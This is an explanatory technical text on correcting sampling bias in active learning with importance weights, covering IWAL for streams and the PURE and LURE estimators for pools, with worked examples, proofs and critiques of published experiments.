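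Bach worked with generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, and chose examples from a pool one at a time. He developed his method partly because other researchers had found cases where uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection. At each step, the method estimates how much the next label would reduce the risk under various selection distributions, and picks the best mixture of them while limiting the variance of the weights. After each new label, it interpolates between the current weights and the full importance weights, choosing the combination with the lowest estimated risk. This applies Shimodaira's advice for moderate sample sizes at each step of active learning.

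Bach's results for misspecified models assume that the picks are independent of one another. In practice, each pick depends on the model fitted so far, and for that case he proved the result only for correct models, which would converge without weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues pointed out this gap. They also criticised the analyses by Bach and Sugiyama for describing only what happens as the number of labels grows without limit, because such analyses do not bound how many labels a learner needs.

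### A test with linear regression

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether weighting improves a trained model, using the same 101 points and distance-based selection rule as in their test of a fixed line. The true curve was zero for negative x and rose with ripples for positive x. The labelled set contained too many points from the small cluster near x = −1, which pulled the unweighted line away from the fit for the other 95 per cent of the population.

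The researchers fitted lines to the same chosen points with and without weights, repeated this over 1,000 acquisition runs, and measured each line's loss on 10,100 points from the population. The weighted lines had a lower test loss and came close to the best possible line even with few labels. A second selection rule, which picked the most distant point 90 per cent of the time and a random point otherwise, gave similar results. The weights made the estimated loss of a fixed line more variable in this experiment, but the benefit of removing the bias outweighed the added variance.

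The conditions strongly favoured weighting. The line fitted the curve poorly, the selection rule concentrated on a small and unusual group, and the labels had no noise, which removed one of the main drawbacks of weighting. With noisy labels or a gentler curve, the gain would have been smaller and could have disappeared when there were few labels. In the same paper, weighting did not improve neural networks, which are flexible enough to follow such a curve.

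## How is the bias corrected when examples arrive one at a time?

The results that Bach and Sugiyama proved for misspecified models assume that the choice of which examples to label does not depend on earlier labels. Importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), which Beygelzimer and colleagues developed for streams of examples, removes this restriction.

### The procedure

The learner starts with a set H of candidate models, which the literature calls hypotheses, and receives a stream of independent examples from the population. It handles the t-th example in four steps:

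1. Compute a selection probability p_t from the input x_t and the record of earlier steps.
2. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability p_t.
3. After heads, buy the label y_t and store the example with weight 1/p_t. After tails, move on without the label.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

Any training algorithm that accepts weights can carry out the last step, as Beygelzimer and colleagues point out.

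Let Q_t be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After T examples, the weighted estimate of a candidate's risk is

$$\hat R_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t), y_t\big).$$

Only examples whose labels the learner requested contribute to the sum, but the divisor T counts every example that arrived. An example with a selection probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 10 because it represents itself and, on average, nine similar examples that the learner skipped.

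Suppose that 1,000 messages reach a spam filter. The learner selects each of 100 doubtful messages for labelling with probability 1 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.1, so it requests about 190 labels. If the filter is wrong on 30 of the doubtful messages and 18 of the others, its true error rate is 4.8 per cent. The labelled set will contain all 30 mistakes on doubtful messages and, on average, 1.8 of the other 18, so the naive estimate is about 17 per cent. The weighted estimate multiplies each mistake by the inverse of its selection probability, so its average is (30 + 10 × 1.8)/1,000, or 4.8 per cent.

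### Why the estimate is unbiased

It may seem that the weights should fail when p_t depends on past labels, since those labels are themselves random. The proof avoids this difficulty by considering one step at a time. Fix a candidate h and look at the moment just before the t-th coin flip. The past is settled by then, so p_t is an ordinary number. The coin lands heads with probability p_t whatever the hidden label is, and therefore

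$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t),y_t)\,\Big|\,\text{past}, x_t, y_t\Big] = \frac{p_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t),y_t) = \ell(h(x_t),y_t).$$

Each new example comes from the population regardless of what happened earlier, so averaging over x_t and y_t gives the population risk R(h). Every term therefore has expectation R(h), and so does the average of the terms.

The proof requires every p_t to be above zero and the coin flip not to depend on the label it might reveal. It does not require the model to be correct. The learner also does not have to estimate any densities, as it would under covariate shift from an unknown source. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) likewise notes that IWAL can compute the exact correction because it set the selection probabilities itself.

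Beygelzimer and colleagues also had to show that the estimate converges as examples accumulate. The usual results for averages assume independent terms, but here an early label can change many later selection probabilities. Their proof uses a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is always zero, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's total winnings in a fair game are an example, because the expected gain from each bet is zero however the gambler adjusts the stakes after earlier results. In IWAL, the weighted loss at step t minus R(h) corresponds to the gain, and the selection probability determines the stakes.

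If each gain has a maximum size, Azuma's inequality implies that the total after T steps will usually be no further from zero than a few multiples of √T times that size. The error in the estimate is this total divided by T, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as it would for independent terms.

### What a minimum probability costs

With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a weighted loss can be as large as 1/p_t. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore assume first that no selection probability falls below some constant p_min. For a finite set of candidates, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's estimate satisfies

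$$\big|\hat R_T(h) - R(h)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt 2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}},$$

where |H| is the number of candidates. The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so the candidate with the lowest weighted loss converges in risk to the best one in H. This makes the learner consistent for every distribution and every finite H, which uncertainty sampling failed to be in the four-group example.

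The guarantee weakens when p_min is small. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the learner may need up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is 200 times as many for p_min = 0.1 and 20,000 times as many for p_min = 0.01.

These factors are far too pessimistic for typical cases. A learner that gives every example a probability of 0.1 is taking a random tenth of the stream. It needs about ten times as many examples as a learner that requests every label, but roughly the same number of labels. The bound is too loose because Azuma's inequality depends only on how large a term can be, and a term of size 1/p_t is rare when p_t is small. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, also used the variance of each term, which is at most 1/p_t. In their bound, the number of examples needed grows mainly in proportion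 to 1/p_min rather than its square.

### The loss-weighting rule

IWAL's guarantee of unbiasedness leaves open how to set p_t. The loss-weighting rule of Beygelzimer and colleagues keeps a list H_t of candidates that are still in contention. After each step, it drops any candidate whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest one by more than

$$\Delta_t = \sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\ln\frac{2t(t+1)|H|^2}{\delta}}.$$

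For the next example, it finds the largest difference in loss that any two remaining candidates could have, under whichever label makes the difference largest:

$$p_t = \max_{f,g\in H_t}\;\max_{y}\;\big[\ell(f(x_t),y) - \ell(g(x_t),y)\big].$$

Suppose two spam filters remain, and each predicts the probability that a message is spam. The loss is the squared difference between that probability and the label (1 for spam, 0 otherwise). On one message the filters predict 0.9 and 0.6. Their losses would differ by 0.15 if the message were spam and by 0.45 if it were not, so p_t is the larger difference, 0.45. On another message they predict 0.98 and 0.95. The larger difference is 0.058, so the label would have a weight of 1/0.058, or about 17.

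That large weight does little harm because the learner needs only the difference between two filters' losses to choose between them. For this message, the difference is at most 0.058, so multiplying it by the weight of 17 gives at most 1. The same bound holds for every example and every pair of remaining candidates, since p_t is at least as large as their difference in loss. The rule needs no p_min because selection probabilities become small only where the candidates' losses are nearly equal.

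A selection probability can be zero if the remaining candidates all make the same prediction. Skipping such an example does not affect their ranking, but it makes their estimated losses too low on average. The rule is suitable for finding the best model, but estimating that model's error rate as well would require selection probabilities above zero everywhere.

Under the 0–1 loss, the losses of two classifiers differ by 1 if they disagree and by 0 if they agree. Every p_t is therefore 0 or 1, and every requested label has a weight of 1. The rule is then to request a label whenever the remaining classifiers disagree, as in the earlier unweighted methods. Losses that vary more smoothly produce weights other than 1.

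With probability at least 1 − δ, the best candidate always stays on the list, and the learner's choice after T examples has a risk within 2Δ_{T−1} of the best. A supervised learner given all T labels would have a similar guarantee, apart from constants. But Δ_t shrinks slowly. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, it is still 0.50 after 1,000 examples, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1, and it takes 100,000 examples to reach 0.06. A learner that followed the theory exactly would therefore discard very few candidates at first and save few labels.

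### How many labels the rule needs

For a suitable class of losses, Beygelzimer and colleagues bound the expected number of labels in the first T steps by

$$4\,\kappa\,K\Big(R^{*}T + O\big(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\big)\Big),$$

where R* is the lowest risk that any candidate achieves. The disagreement coefficient κ measures how widely the candidates close to the best one can spread their disagreements. If each differs from the best on 1 per cent of inputs, but on a different 1 per cent, then together they disagree over a large region and κ is large. The constant K compares how much a change in prediction matters under one label and under the other. It is 1 for the 0–1 loss. For the logistic loss it can be as large as 1 + e^B when the model's outputs lie between −B and B, and for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, it is infinite.

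When some candidate is perfect, R* is zero and the number of labels grows roughly as √T, so the share of the stream that the learner labels shrinks towards zero. Otherwise the bound's first term eventually dominates. With κ = K = 1 and R* = 0.05, for example, the bound approaches 20 per cent of the stream. Two classifiers that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time can err on different inputs and so disagree on up to 10 per cent of inputs. If their risks are equal, more labels will not eliminate either one, and the learner keeps requesting labels where they disagree.

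No other selection rule can avoid a term of this kind in general. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that for any class of classifiers there is a distribution on which every active learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{d\,(R^{*})^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

labels to have an even chance of coming within ε of the best error rate. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The corresponding figure for supervised learning is dR*/ε², so on such distributions active learning saves at most a factor of about 1/R*. Matching a supervised learner that has T labels takes on the order of R*T labels, which agrees with the first term of the upper bound.

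The proof places most of the data at one common point with an obvious label and spreads the rest over d − 1 rare points with very noisy labels. For a best error rate of 10 per cent and ε = 0.01, the common point makes up 76 per cent of the data. Each rare point has a positive label either 58 or 42 per cent of the time. The learner can ignore the common point, but it still needs many labels at each rare point to find out which rate applies.

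### The original experiments

Beygelzimer and colleagues first tested the loss-weighting rule on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, with 2,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. They compressed each image from 784 numbers to 25 and fitted linear classifiers under the logistic loss. They replaced the theoretical slack with simpler versions, √(d/t) and 1/√t, where d is the number of dimensions. With either version, the learner requested fewer than a third of the labels and performed about as well as one trained on all 2,000.

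A second version avoids the search over all remaining candidates. It buys every label in the first tenth of the training data and trains ten decision trees on resampled copies of that portion. These trees stand in for the list of candidates. The selection probability for a later example is

$$p = p_{\min} + (1-p_{\min})\times(\text{largest difference in loss between two trees}),$$

with p_min = 0.1. Under the 0–1 loss, the learner therefore always buys a label when the trees disagree and buys one in ten when they agree. A final decision tree then learns from the weighted examples. On the same digits, this version matched a tree trained on all the labels while using 65.6 per cent of them. The researchers also ran it on five standard datasets:

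| Dataset | Error with IWAL | Error with all labels | Share of labels bought | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40.0% | 2,000 |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75.0% | 6,000 |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 67.6% | 230 |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44.2% | 1,380 |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82.2% | 500 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that IWAL saved many labels in every experiment without any loss of performance. The letter dataset may be an exception, with 48 more mistakes among 6,000 test examples. IWAL made one or two more mistakes each on spambase and yeast, and misclassified about seven fewer patients on pima. Each dataset has only one result and no error bars, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

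A more serious limitation is that the table does not test whether a random 75 per cent of the letter data would have done as well as the 75 per cent IWAL chose. It also does not include an unweighted learner trained on the same labels. The experiments therefore show that IWAL works with fewer labels, but not how much of the saving came from active selection or whether the weights helped.

### Learning without a list of candidates

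A list of remaining candidates is hard to search, and a single computational error can permanently remove the best candidate. Beygelzimer and colleagues addressed both problems in their 2010 paper by comparing just two classifiers at each step. The first has the lowest weighted error so far. The second has the lowest weighted error among the classifiers that disagree with the first on the new example. Let G be the difference between their weighted errors.

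If G is small, the past labels are nearly as compatible with one answer as with the other, and the learner buys the label with certainty. As G grows, the selection probability falls roughly in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{1}{G^{2}}+\frac{1}{G}\Big)\frac{\log t}{t}.$$

With the constants used in the experiments, a gap of 20 percentage points gives a selection probability of 1 after 1,000 examples, about 0.25 after 10,000 and about 0.03 after 100,000. The learner requests the label less often because the same gap is stronger evidence when it is based on more data.

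The resulting bounds on error and the number of labels are similar to those for the loss-weighting rule under the 0–1 loss, including the term proportional to R*T. If few classifiers that disagree with the best one on many inputs come close to its error rate, the number of labels grows more slowly than T, even when R* is above zero.

Because the probability never reaches zero, the stored data also give unbiased estimates for classifiers outside H. Someone can therefore collect labels for one type of model and later use them to evaluate another. The weighted estimates can also help to choose a selection rule. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a 2015 method by Hsu and Lin that switches between several rules and uses weighted accuracy to judge which works best.

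The 2010 experiments used decision trees and, unlike the 2009 table, compared learners with equal numbers of labels. Active learning was barely better than random labelling on 3s and 5s, moderately better on all ten digits, and much better on KDDCUP99, a set of network connections whose classes are easier to separate. This pattern fits the theory, since the unavoidable term is small when the best classifier makes few mistakes. The small gain on 3s and 5s is also a reason for caution about the earlier result on those digits, although the two experiments used different selection rules and the first used linear classifiers.

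### Streams that change

The IWAL proofs assume that every example comes from the same population, but many real streams change over time. Spammers, for example, change their wording to evade filters. Chu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased online active learning in data streams*, tested weighted selection on 30 consecutive days of user comments from a commercial news site. They chose selection probabilities to reduce the variance of the weighted estimates and updated a Bayesian linear classifier as the labels arrived.

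Their patent, *Online active learning in user-generated content streams* (2018), gives more detail. Human editors had classified the comments as abusive or clean, and the learners obtained labels for between 5 and 50 per cent of them. Classifiers trained with weights of 1/p tended to do better than those trained with equal weights. Among the weighted learners, active selection tended to do better than random selection.

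It is unclear whether removing the bias explains the first result. Weighting also improved random selection, which causes no active learning bias when the selection rate is constant. A constant weight of 10 would make this kind of classifier treat each label as ten observations and adapt faster, so part of the advantage may have come from larger updates.

Weights also cannot correct for a change in the stream, because they make the labelled examples represent everything that has arrived, including old comments that no longer resemble new ones. Chu and colleagues therefore multiplied the influence of past data by a factor slightly below 1 at each update. A factor of 0.9999 worked best. At that rate, a label loses nearly two-thirds of its influence over the next 10,000 updates. A factor of 0.9995 gave worse performance than leaving the influence of past data unchanged.

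### Sharper elimination of candidates

In *Active Learning with Disagreement Graphs*, Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues (2019) returned to the original list of candidates. They observed that the label bound can be useless for the logistic loss. If the outputs lie between −2 and 2, K can be as large as 8.4, and the bound exceeds the number of examples in the stream when R* is above about 0.03. They removed K from the bound by measuring the distance between two candidates using the labels that actually occur instead of the worst label for each input.

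They also changed the rule for dropping candidates. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate how much two candidates disagree on average, and the more similar two candidates are, the smaller the possible error in the estimated difference between their losses. Their algorithm IWAL-D therefore allows less slack to candidates that resemble the current leader, down to about half the original amount. A further version, IZOOM, replaces the dropped candidates with new ones made by mixing the leader with other survivors. This can lower R* and therefore the number of labels needed.

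The tests used eight datasets, with 50 repetitions each, and started with 3,000 random linear classifiers as candidates. With the same number of labels, IWAL-D had a lower error than IWAL on some datasets and about the same error on others. IZOOM did better than IWAL on almost all the datasets, even when IWAL started with 12,000 candidates. Much of this gain probably reflects how poor a fixed list of random classifiers is, since IWAL also improved considerably with 12,000 candidates instead of 3,000.

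### Assumptions that neural networks do not meet

When the model class is very flexible, both selection rules barely distinguish between examples, and the learner requests nearly every label. A large neural network can usually fit every label collected so far while giving either answer on a new input. For almost any new input, some pair of well-fitting networks will therefore disagree, so the loss-weighting rule sets p_t close to 1. Under the 2010 rule, forcing the opposite answer barely raises the error, so G stays near zero and the label is usually requested.

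The algorithms also assume that the learner can find the candidate with the lowest weighted loss. Training a neural network does not guarantee this, and finding the two most different networks among all those that fit well would be even harder. The bootstrap version is a practical alternative, since a few trained networks could replace the ten trees. The estimates for a fixed network would remain unbiased as long as p_min is above zero, but the selection probabilities would reflect only the disagreements among those few networks.

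The guarantees also weaken as the hypothesis class H grows. Even the small image classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used has about 80,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln|H| is about 1.8 million. The first IWAL bound then guarantees nothing until the stream exceeds 3.5 million examples, even if the learner requests every label. With p_min = 0.1, the figure rises to 350 million.

Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, replace the size of the class with a measure of how much a particular training procedure retains from its data. In their setup, each example arrives with a twin, and a fair coin flip determines which of the two the learner may use. If the trained model's losses give little information about the coin flips, the model has not adapted much to the examples it saw, and its training loss must be close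 to its loss on new data. The measure can be small even for a large network if training depends only weakly on individual examples. Their result for active learning still assumes a minimum selection probability, so it does not cover rules that set some probabilities to zero.

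## How is the bias corrected when labels are drawn from a fixed pool?

The weights that work for streams fail for pools. Every new example in a stream comes from the same population, but each labeled item drops out of a pool, so the next pick comes from a smaller set with a different average loss. Farquhar and colleagues published a general correction for active learning in 2021, although survey statisticians had worked out the core of it in 1956.

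### The obvious weights

Let i_m be the item picked at step m and q_m its selection probability. By analogy with streams, the obvious weight is 1/(Nq_m), the item's fair share of the average divided by its actual chance of selection. This works for the first pick:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_1(n)\,\frac{\ell_n}{N q_1(n)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n = R_{\text{pool}}.$$

At the second step, the sum runs only over the items still in the pool, so the expected weighted loss is their total loss divided by N. This leaves out the item already taken, and each further step leaves out one more.

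In the earlier pool of four, the losses are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, and the selection chances are proportional to 1, 1, 1 and 3. The losses total 2.0, so the pool risk is 0.5, and the first weighted loss also averages 0.5. But the first pick removes a loss of 0.733 on average. The remaining losses then total 1.267, and the second weighted loss averages 1.267/4, or 0.317. Over two labels the estimate averages 0.408, which is 18 per cent too low, whereas the unweighted average was too high at 0.64. The bias grows with further labels. With all four items labelled, the estimate would average 0.27, even though every loss would be known by then.

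Survey statisticians often weight each item by 1/π_n instead, where π_n is the item's overall chance of being in the sample by the end. This would remove the bias here too, but an active learner usually cannot compute π_n because it depends on what the learner would have picked after every other possible sequence of labels, including labels that nobody has seen.

### Drawing with replacement

An early solution was to leave labelled items in the pool. Ganti and Gray (2011), in *UPAL*, describe an algorithm (the name stands for unbiased pool-based active learning) that gives every item a positive probability in every round, labelled or not, and draws one. If the item already has a label, the algorithm reuses it. After T rounds, the estimated risk is

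$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\ell_{i_t}}{N\,p_t(i_t)},$$

where p_t(i) is the probability of drawing item i in round t. Nothing ever leaves the pool, so every term has the pool risk as its expectation. Ganti and Gray allow repeat draws for this reason, and warn that the estimate might lose its unbiasedness without them.

The selection probabilities mix uniform sampling with uncertainty sampling. In round t, a share t^(−1/4) of the probability is spread evenly over the pool, and the rest is divided in proportion to the entropy of each item's predicted label. The first draw is therefore uniform, and the even share falls to a half by round 16 and a tenth by round 10,000.

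Imberg, Jonasson and Axelson-Fisk (2020), in *Optimal sampling in unbiased active learning*, restate the method in survey-sampling terms and note that, like other weighted fits, it is generally robust to model misspecification.

The drawback is that the same item can be drawn more than once. In the pool of four, if the chances stay the same, two draws pick the same item one time in three. A repeat requires no new label, but it adds no information, and repeats become more common as the learner concentrates on fewer items. Even after every item has a label, UPAL's estimate depends on how often each one happened to be drawn, although a plain average would by then be exact.

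Farquhar and colleagues add that retraining a model on duplicates is wasteful or, in some settings, impossible. They also object that UPAL gives too much weight to items drawn early. An item first drawn in round 1 has more chances to be drawn again than one first drawn later, and it gains weight each time.

Ganti and Gray's guarantee for the trained model is also weak. They prove consistency only for the squared loss and a truly linear relationship, where the unweighted fit would also converge. Their proof allows bounded random noise in the labels, although Farquhar and colleagues say it requires noiseless ones. The bound on the excess risk contains a term proportional to N/√T. For a pool of 1,000 items, that ratio falls below 1 only after a million draws. By then, draws from the evenly spread share alone would have picked each item about 42 times on average, so the learner would almost certainly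 have labelled the whole pool.

Ganti and Gray compared test errors over the first 300 labels. On MNIST images of 3s and 5s, UPAL clearly beat random labelling and roughly matched a slower batch method. On a dataset of wine ratings, random labelling beat every active method. Ganti and Gray present the results as evidence for importance weighting, but their unweighted comparison learner picked its labels at random. On two datasets it did far worse than another unweighted learner trained on random labels, and missing weights cannot explain that gap. A fair test would have trained an unweighted model on the labels that UPAL chose.

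### PURE: adding back what is already known

Farquhar and colleagues draw without replacement and repair the estimate instead. Just before step m, the learner has labelled m − 1 items and knows their losses exactly, so it only has to estimate the total loss of the rest. The next pick provides an estimate. Dividing its loss by its selection probability gives, on average,

$$\sum_{n\ \text{remaining}} q_m(n)\,\frac{\ell_n}{q_m(n)} = \sum_{n\ \text{remaining}} \ell_n .$$

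Adding the known losses and dividing by N gives an estimate of the pool risk:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t} + \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{q_m}\right).$$

Suppose the learner has taken the hardest item from the pool of four. Each of the other three now has a one in three chance of being picked next. If the next pick has a loss of 0.2, a₂ is (1.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45, and if its loss is 0.4, a₂ is (1.2 + 1.2)/4 = 0.6. Two of the three remaining items have a loss of 0.2, so the average of a₂ is 0.5.

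The same argument holds after any sequence of earlier picks and labels, so the learner may retrain its model or change its acquisition function between labels. PURE, the plain unbiased risk estimator, is the average of a₁ to a_M. It is unbiased for the pool risk because each term is. If the pool is a random sample from the population, PURE is also unbiased for the population risk.

For computation it is easier to collect everything that multiplies each loss. The loss picked at step m appears once in its own term and again, divided by N, in each of the M − m later terms:

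$$\hat R_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{Nq_m}+\frac{M-m}{N}\right)\ell_{i_m}.$$

The second part of the weight is what the obvious weights lacked.

### Des Raj's estimator of 1956

PURE coincides with an estimator that Des Raj published in 1956 for surveys that sample units with unequal probabilities and without replacement. *Desraj Ordered Estimator*, a routine written in the statistical language R, computes the following quantity for the i-th unit in the sample and then averages over the units:

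$$t_i = \sum_{j<i} y_j + y_i\,\frac{1-\sum_{j<i}p_j}{p_i}.$$

Here y is the value of interest, such as a farm's harvest, and p_i is the unit's probability of being drawn first. Once some units have gone, the probabilities of the others are scaled up to sum to one, so the selection probability at step i is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-\sum_{j<i}p_j}.$$

Substituting this and replacing harvests with losses gives t_i = N a_i, so Des Raj's estimator of the population total equals N times PURE.

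The only difference is that PURE is more general, because it lets the learner compute new probabilities after each label, while the survey formula rescales a single initial set. The same proof works for both. Farquhar and colleagues do not cite Des Raj and seem to have found the formula independently. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, had already noticed the connection in another part of machine learning, where the same idea of summing the items taken and sampling the rest helps train models that make discrete choices.

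### Early picks count for more

PURE has an odd property. Suppose that the learner picks uniformly, so that q_m = 1/(N − m + 1). There is nothing to correct, and one would expect every weight to equal 1. Instead the weight at step m is

$$1+\frac{M-2m+1}{N},$$

which is above 1 for early picks and below 1 for late ones. With two labels from a pool of four, the first loss gets a weight of 1.25 and the second 0.75. If the learner labels all 100 items in a pool, the weights run from 1.99 down to 0.01, and PURE generally misses the pool risk although all the losses are known. The estimate is still right on average, since chance alone decides which item comes first. When M is a small fraction of N the effect is slight: for 100 labels from 10,000 items, the weights stay between 0.99 and 1.01.

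The imbalance arises because PURE weights all its terms equally. The first term, a₁, estimates the whole pool's loss from a single item. Later terms contain more known losses and leave less to be estimated, so it makes sense to give them more weight.

### LURE: levelling the weights

Any weighted average of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased, if the weights are fixed in advance. LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, replaces the plain average of the a_m with (1/M)Σc_m a_m, where the constants c_m sum to M and depend only on m, M and N. Collecting the multiples of each loss as before, the item picked at step m now has the weight

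$$v_m = \frac{c_m}{Nq_m}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=m+1}^{M}c_t .$$

Farquhar and colleagues choose the constants so that v_m averages 1 at every step. The average of 1/q_m is easy to find. Each remaining item contributes its probability times the inverse of that probability, which is 1, so the total is the number of remaining items, N − m + 1. The requirement is therefore

$$\frac{N-m+1}{N}\,c_m+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=m+1}^{M}c_t = 1\qquad\text{for every } m .$$

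These equations can be solved backwards from the last step. For m = M the sum is empty, and c_M = N/(N − M + 1). Subtracting the equation for m + 1 from the equation for m gives

$$(N-m+1)\,c_m = (N-m-1)\,c_{m+1},$$

and repeated substitution leads to

$$c_m=\frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)} .$$

The constants grow with m, so later terms do count for more. Putting them back into the expression for v_m gives the estimator in its usual form:

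$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_{i_m},\qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\,\big(u_m-1\big),\qquad\text{where}\qquad u_m=\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}.$$

The product (N − m + 1)q_m compares an item's selection probability with its probability under uniform picking. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An item that was twice as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling has a bracket of −0.5, and one that was half as likely has a bracket of +1. The fraction in front reduces the correction as the budget takes up more of the pool. When M equals N it is zero, all the weights are 1, and LURE is exactly the pool risk. (The formula gives 0/0 for the very last item in that case, so a program has to set that weight to 1 itself.)

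Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE over PURE in all cases, mainly because its variance is usually lower. LURE's weights depend on M, so they have to be recomputed whenever the learner acquires more labels.

### All the outcomes for two labels

With N = 4 and M = 2, c₁ is 2/3 and c₂ is 4/3, so LURE gives the second term twice the influence of the first. If the learner picks the hardest item first, its selection probability is 0.5, twice the uniform rate, and its weight is 1 + (2/3)(0.5 − 1) = 0.667. The second pick has a weight of 1. If the losses are 1.2 for the first pick and 0.2 for the second, LURE is (0.667 × 1.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

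There are seven distinct outcomes, counting the two items with a loss of 0.2 as interchangeable:

| Losses in order of picking | Chance | Unweighted | Weights of 1/(Nq) | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.2 | 10/30 | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 1.2, 0.4 | 5/30 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.2, 1.2 | 6/30 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| 0.4, 1.2 | 3/30 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
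| 0.2, 0.2 | 2/30 | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 2/30 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 2/30 | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.475 | 0.433 |
| **Average** | | **0.640** | **0.408** | **0.500** | **0.500** |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding the results gives exactly 0.5 for both PURE and LURE. A single run can still be far from this average, with estimates ranging from 0.3 to 0.6.

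The weights sum to M on average, but they need not do so within one run. They add up to 1.67 in the first row and to 3 in the fifth. Farquhar and colleagues state in their appendix that LURE's weights always sum to M, but only the constants c_m do.

### The order of the picks

The first and third rows of the table contain the same two labels, yet LURE gives 0.500 for one row and 0.467 for the other. The order in which the learner picked the two items gives no information about their losses, so this difference is noise. Des Raj's estimator in survey sampling had the same problem. A year after it was published, Murthy's *Ordered and unordered estimators in sampling without replacement* (1957) fixed this by averaging the estimate over all the orders that could have produced the sample, each weighted by its probability. For these two labels, both PURE and LURE then become 0.488. Kool and colleagues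 explain that the averaged estimator stays unbiased and that its variance is equal or lower.

The gain can be noticeable in tiny populations. Singh (2025), in *Generalisation of Das & Mohanty Sampling Scheme*, reproduces variances for three artificial populations of four units each. The variance of Murthy's version is 15 per cent lower than that of Des Raj's on two of them and 20 per cent lower on the third. In a large pool with few labels, the order has little effect on the estimate if the scores stay fixed, so the gain would be much smaller.

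Active learning also makes the averaging computationally intensive. The probability of picking the items in another order depends on how the learner would have scored the pool after seeing the labels in that order, so the averaging could require retraining the model on every subset of the labelled items, which is already about a thousand models for ten labels. The method is practical when one set of scores determines all the picks.

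### Items that can never be picked

PURE and LURE require a record of each item's selection probability at the time it was picked, the order of the picks, and the size of the pool. An initial random batch can be included by using the probabilities of uniform selection.

They also need every remaining item to have a probability above zero at every step. Otherwise the sum over the remaining items skips some of them, and no weight on the labelled items can make up for it. If the learner always ignores a set I of items, PURE and LURE have the same bias:

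$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - R_{\text{pool}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in I}\ell_n .$$

If the selection rule never considers some items, the estimate is too low by those items' share of the total loss. For example, if a filter never considers messages in Welsh for labelling, and those messages account for 3 per cent of the total loss, the estimate will be 3 per cent too low. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a small bias of this kind may be tolerable if it allows a useful selection rule.

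Always picking the top-scoring item is the extreme case, because every other item then has zero probability of being picked at that step. With q_m = 1, the LURE weight reduces to (M − m + 1)/(N − m + 1). For 100 labels from a pool of 10,000, the weights fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the estimate is roughly half a per cent of the average loss on the chosen items. Since these items were certain to be picked, their labels give no information about the loss on the others. Weighting the labels afterwards therefore cannot correct the standard form of uncertainty sampling or BALD, which always picks the top-scoring item.

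The remedy is to add some randomness to the selection, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The first uses a softmax to pick each item with probability proportional to e^(Ts), where s is the item's score and a larger T favours the top scores more strongly. The second picks uniformly from the remaining items with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the top-scoring item.

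A softmax gives every item a positive probability, but some of these probabilities can be negligibly small. In their experiments with image classifiers, Farquhar and colleagues used BALD scores and set T to 10,000. An item that scores 0.0001 lower than another is then 2.7 times less likely to be picked. An item that scores 0.01 lower is less likely by a factor of about 10⁴³ and will never be picked in practice. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, but in any realistic number of runs it would behave as if such items had been ignored. The consistency proof for PURE and LURE therefore requires every item's probability to remain at least some fixed fraction of 1/N as the pool grows, which is a stronger condition than being positive.

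The ε rule guarantees such a floor, but it uses the labels very unevenly. With ε = 0.1, at the fiftieth of 100 picks from 10,000 items, the top-scoring item gets a weight of about 0.005 if picked, and any other item gets a weight of about 10. Nine-tenths of the labels then contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends mainly on the ten or so random picks. A softmax with a moderate T spreads the weights more gradually. Mixing it with a small uniform share, much as UPAL does with its entropy scores, adds a floor.

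### Choosing labels in batches

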